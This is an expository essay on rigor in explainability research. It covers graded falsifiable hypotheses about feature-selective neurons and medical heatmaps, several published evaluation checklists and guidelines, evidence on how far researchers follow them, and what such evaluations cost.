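The very weak version is the claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, which is too vague to refute.

The weak version is that if feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. This adds a prediction that could turn out to be false. But finding such neurons would prove little, because some might appear by chance and others might do nothing important.

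The average version of the hypothesis replaces "important" with "necessary for the highest accuracy on new data" and predicts that ablating feature-selective neurons will lower that accuracy. The hypothesis is now causal, and it specifies both the experiment and the expected result. But it includes no comparison with ablating other neurons, and ablating almost any neuron might lower accuracy a little.

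The strong version tests two competing explanations, and researchers would learn something from either result. If single neurons matter, ablating a curve neuron should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on combinations of neurons, ablating a combination that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

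Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version also separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems too generous, because both experiments remove something from a trained network and so test what the network needs, not what would be enough for it. The comparison also needs another control, because a combination of many neurons may carry more activity than a single neuron, and removing it could do more damage for that reason alone. Researchers could check this by removing random combinations with the same amount of activity.

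The same steps work for a claim about a medical heatmap. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and the heatmap highlights a patch of the left lung.

| Version | Claim | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | This heatmap shows why the model diagnosed pneumonia. | "Shows why" has no definite meaning, so any heatmap would fit. |
| Weak | If the heatmap explains the diagnosis, it should highlight the lungs. | The lungs fill much of the X-ray, so random patches would often pass. The model may also have used something else, such as a hospital's label in the corner. |
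| Average | If the model relied on the highlighted patch, its pneumonia score should fall when we replace the patch with healthy-looking tissue. | Replacing any patch might lower the score, and this X-ray may be unusual. |
| Strong | Across 500 X-rays, replacing the highlighted patch should lower the score more than replacing a random patch of lung of the same size. If the model relies on the hospital's label, removing the label should lower the score more. | The test doesn't show what it was about the patch that mattered, or whether the heatmap helps a doctor. |

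Suppose the average score starts at 0.90. If it falls to 0.60 without the highlighted patches, 0.85 without the random ones and 0.88 without the label, the heatmaps pass. If the three scores are instead 0.80, 0.79 and 0.30, the model mostly relied on the label and the heatmaps were misleading. The team could make the test harder by training a second model to rely on the label and checking whether the highlighting moves to the corner, as it should.

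The strong version claims less than the original sentence. It describes only where the model found its evidence, so a team that ran just this test shouldn't write that the heatmap shows why the model made its diagnosis.

### A checklist for papers

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) turns similar advice into a five-point checklist and lists typical failures for each point.

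| Point | What a paper should have | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise objective | Circular or undefined goals |
| Falsifiable claims | Claims that an experiment could refute | Claims treated as axioms, without evidence |
| Faithfulness | A clear objective and a test of it | Visualization offered as validation |
| Application | A clear real-world use | Vague claims such as "helps trust" |
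| Evaluation in context | A test with users in the intended setting | Only synthetic metrics |

Offering visualization as validation means presenting a sensible-looking heatmap as proof that the method works, when the heatmap itself still needs testing. "Helps trust" is a failure because people should trust a model only as much as it deserves. Yet in the team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 59% said their explanations were meant to enhance trust.

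Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a clear definition, because these have the precise aim of finding the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the output. Their example of an unclear definition is a method that extracts "human-understandable concepts" when nobody has defined what a concept is. They accept that perhaps no paper meets all five points, but say that earlier papers have met each of them separately.

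Their analysis of 617 conference papers roughly shows where the field stood before the checklist. About 76% of the papers claimed to show a concrete benefit of explanations, such as finding a fault in a model, but only 11% claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally. More than 11% may have met the checklist's first point, because the analysis counted only mathematical definitions and the checklist also allows precise definitions in words.

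The last two points don't suit every paper. A team that claims only to have made heatmaps more faithful has no particular users to test them with. It seems reasonable to apply these points only to methods that are supposed to be useful to someone. Even then, the checklist allows a validated functional metric when a test with users isn't possible. When a paper does need a human study, the checklist is too easy to satisfy, because it has no requirements for control groups or sample sizes, and a test with three sympathetic doctors could count.

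### How the other guidelines differ

Nauta and colleagues argued in 2022 that an explanation isn't simply good or bad, and listed twelve properties that researchers can evaluate separately:

- Content: correctness (their word for faithfulness), completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, and the complexity of the features in the explanation.
- Presentation: compactness, composition (how the explanation is organized), and confidence (whether it includes a measure of certainty).
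- User: context (whether it suits the user's needs), coherence with what the user already believes, and controllability.

For the cat heatmap, continuity means that a slightly brighter copy of the photograph should get almost the same heatmap. Contrastivity means that the heatmap for "fox" should look different from the one for "cat". Coherence is another term for plausibility, and listing it separately from correctness makes it harder to present evidence of one as evidence of the other.

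Some of the properties conflict, since a complete explanation of a large network is unlikely to be compact. Nauta and colleagues set no minimum scores, so researchers could report only the properties on which their method does well. Nauta and colleagues also hope developers will train models to score well on such metrics, which could make the metrics less reliable.

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong and colleagues give guidelines for human studies, from choosing a measure to reporting the statistics. They recommend a control group without explanations, because a study that only compares explanations with one another can't show whether any of them helps. They also recommend preregistering studies and measuring behavior as well as opinions. Their advice extends to logistics, such as planning where participants will leave their backpacks.

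Rong and colleagues also think researchers should check whether an explanation is faithful before showing it to participants, because otherwise the study may measure only a placebo effect. Rong's group found that most human studies had not checked this thoroughly. The advice is sensible but hard to follow while faithfulness metrics give conflicting results. Researchers may also include unfaithful explanations on purpose, as Baer and colleagues did.

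Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards in user studies, more appreciation of good studies among AI researchers, and less reliance on functional metrics. Nauta and colleagues want more functional metrics. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim resolves much of this apparent disagreement.

| Guidelines | What they require | Of whom | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
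| Leavitt and Morcos | Falsifiable hypotheses, baselines for pictures, quantification, and tests on people where relevant | Anyone who develops or uses explanation methods | Details of how to run a human study |
| Nauta and colleagues | Separate evaluation of twelve properties | Developers of methods | Minimum scores, and which properties matter most for a given purpose |
| Rong and colleagues | Control groups, realistic tasks, preregistration and full reporting | Researchers who run human studies | Guidance for papers that make no claim about people |
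| Pičulin and colleagues | Better user studies and more credit for them | Researchers and the AI community | A substitute for functional tests of faithfulness |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The five points of the checklist | Authors of explainability papers, and reviewers | Standards for the human study itself |

Researchers who study the internals of language models are writing guidelines of their own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels. If researchers can predict from a model's internal activity whether it will refuse a request, they have found an association. If they change that activity and the model refuses more often, they have shown the effect of an intervention. The highest level is a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on one particular prompt if its activity had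 been different.

Evidence for a claim at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. For example, a label that predicts when a sparse autoencoder feature is active is evidence of an association, but people often take it to show which concept the feature represents. This adds to Leavitt and Morcos's advice to test falsifiable hypotheses, because a researcher can follow that advice and still claim more than the test showed.

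*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers state which behavior and which inputs they are explaining, how uncertain the result is, and which rival hypotheses it rules out. The paper acknowledges that researchers could follow this advice and still choose definitions that make their preferred explanation come out best.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They want those guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and warn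 that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

### Have researchers followed the advice?

The advice to quantify is probably the most widely followed, partly because software makes it easy. Quantus is a package with more than 30 metrics, and OpenXAI compares feature attribution methods on models trained with real data. *XAI-Units* (2025) cites a survey that named both among the most popular toolkits. Some researchers have also adopted Quantus's vocabulary. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine several types of data, uses its six groups of metrics: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics.

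These efforts have not produced a shared standard. The same review describes the variety of evaluations as a significant barrier to standardization. *xai_evals* (2025) introduced another toolkit in response to the lack of a standard framework, and XAI-Units is another new one. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list creating a benchmark comparable to ImageNet among the field's open problems.

Having many metrics to choose from also makes it easier to report only the good results. Suppose a new method is no better than its rival and has an even chance of scoring higher on each of 30 unrelated metrics. It would score higher on about 15, and a paper could report only those. Real metrics are often related, so the number of wins would vary more. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing their metrics before they see any results.

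There is less sign that researchers have accepted the advice to test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found that only 11 of the 253 papers they reviewed cited the 2017 critique by Miller and colleagues, which had called for such tests. Six of those 11 (55%) included a human evaluation, almost the same share as among all the on-topic papers they scored (54%). Suh and colleagues concluded that even papers that point to the need for such evaluations don't carry them out, but that is too strong, since six of the 11 did.

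Eleven papers are too few to show whether the critique had an effect, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. All 11 also came from a search for terms related to testing on people, so the comparison can't include authors who read the critique and ignored it completely. The critique has at least become better known, with roughly 15 new citations in 2018–2019 and 100 in 2023–2024.

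Some researchers now specialize in testing other people's methods. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of saliency maps in 52 publications, most of them from after 2020. In 48% of the publications, the user study was the main contribution rather than an addition to a new method. This is progress, although the share of explainability papers with a human study has not visibly risen. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), which reviews 65 user studies, still describes evaluation in the field as rather technical and proposes another guideline for developers.

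It is harder to tell how many researchers preregister their studies. Rong and colleagues call preregistration a common practice, but give no figure for the 97 papers they reviewed. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lack reproducibility, which suggests that open methods and data are not yet the norm.

Collins, in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, recalls that a large replication project in psychology reproduced the results of only 36% of the papers it tested. Many psychology journals and reviewers now expect preregistration and open data, and Collins thinks the field's methods have improved, though its theories are often still weak. This suggests that explainability researchers would take the advice more seriously if a paper's acceptance depended on it, although one field's history can't prove that enforcement caused the improvement.

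Most ideas for reviewers are still proposals. Suh and colleagues want reviewers to challenge authors who claim explainability with little or no evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to treat a good evaluation or a clearly formulated problem as a contribution in its own right. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) suggests that every position paper include a sentence stating what observation or experiment would undermine its central claim. Conferences could easily ask the same of explainability papers. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that mechanistic interpretability did not yet have an approach to checking experiments that was both widely accepted and consistently enforced.

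### Why have earlier calls changed so little?

Papers keep citing the critiques, so lack of awareness is probably not the main reason. Incentives may matter more. According to Srinivas, papers on new methods dominate the large machine learning conferences, and they dominated even the 2023 workshop meant to showcase applications. A researcher who spends months testing an old method may worry that reviewers will see nothing new in the result.

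This is consistent with reviewers being biased toward new methods, but it doesn't prove that they are, because researchers may enjoy inventing methods more than testing them. To find out, we would need to know how often reviewers reject papers that evaluate methods compared with papers that propose new ones.

Researchers who know how to run human studies also tend to work outside machine learning. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* notes that many studies of human-centered approaches come from researchers in human-computer interaction. Rong and colleagues found that even papers with human studies rarely cited work on human cognition. A machine learning researcher may therefore have no colleague who can spot a bad questionnaire, and the researchers who could spot it may not see the method until it is already popular.

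Jessica Hullman gives a more basic reason: the field never settled what an explanation is supposed to do. Methods become popular, critics find what they miss, and the cycle starts again. Leavitt and Morcos noticed a version of this in research on saliency maps. Some teams found flaws in old methods and designed better ones, which turned out to have serious flaws too. Leavitt and Morcos saw this as a sign that science needs iteration and replication. That is fair, but the cycle is more productive if each new method comes with a claim the next team can test.

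### What would the guidelines cost?

Much of the advice takes little work to follow in a typical paper on a new heatmap method. Researchers could write a falsifiable claim in an afternoon. They could test whether the heatmap depends on the network by randomizing the weights and computing a few hundred heatmaps again. Adding an edge detector or random patches as a baseline takes little more work.

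Some functional tests need much more computation, especially those that involve retraining. If a team compares five methods, removes pixels at five levels and runs each combination three times, it has to train 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 networks. A small university group may find this harder to afford than a human study.

Rong and colleagues found that studies in which each participant saw only one condition used about 350 lay participants on average. Paying that many people $12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost $1,400. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues say that online platforms pay their workers poorly, but even at $20 an hour it would cost only about $2,300. Most of the expense is the researchers' time, since they must design the study, obtain ethical approval, run a pilot and analyze the results. Chen and Talwalkar, who tested explanations on realistic tasks, described their user studies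 as time-consuming.

Studies with experts can cost tens of thousands of dollars, as in the example with radiologists. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) suggests running small studies before large ones, as in drug trials. A pilot with ten radiologists could reveal that the colors are confusing or that the task is too easy, and the team could fix this before paying for the full study. But ten people are usually too few to show whether the heatmap helps, so the team shouldn't abandon a promising method because of an unimpressive average in the pilot.
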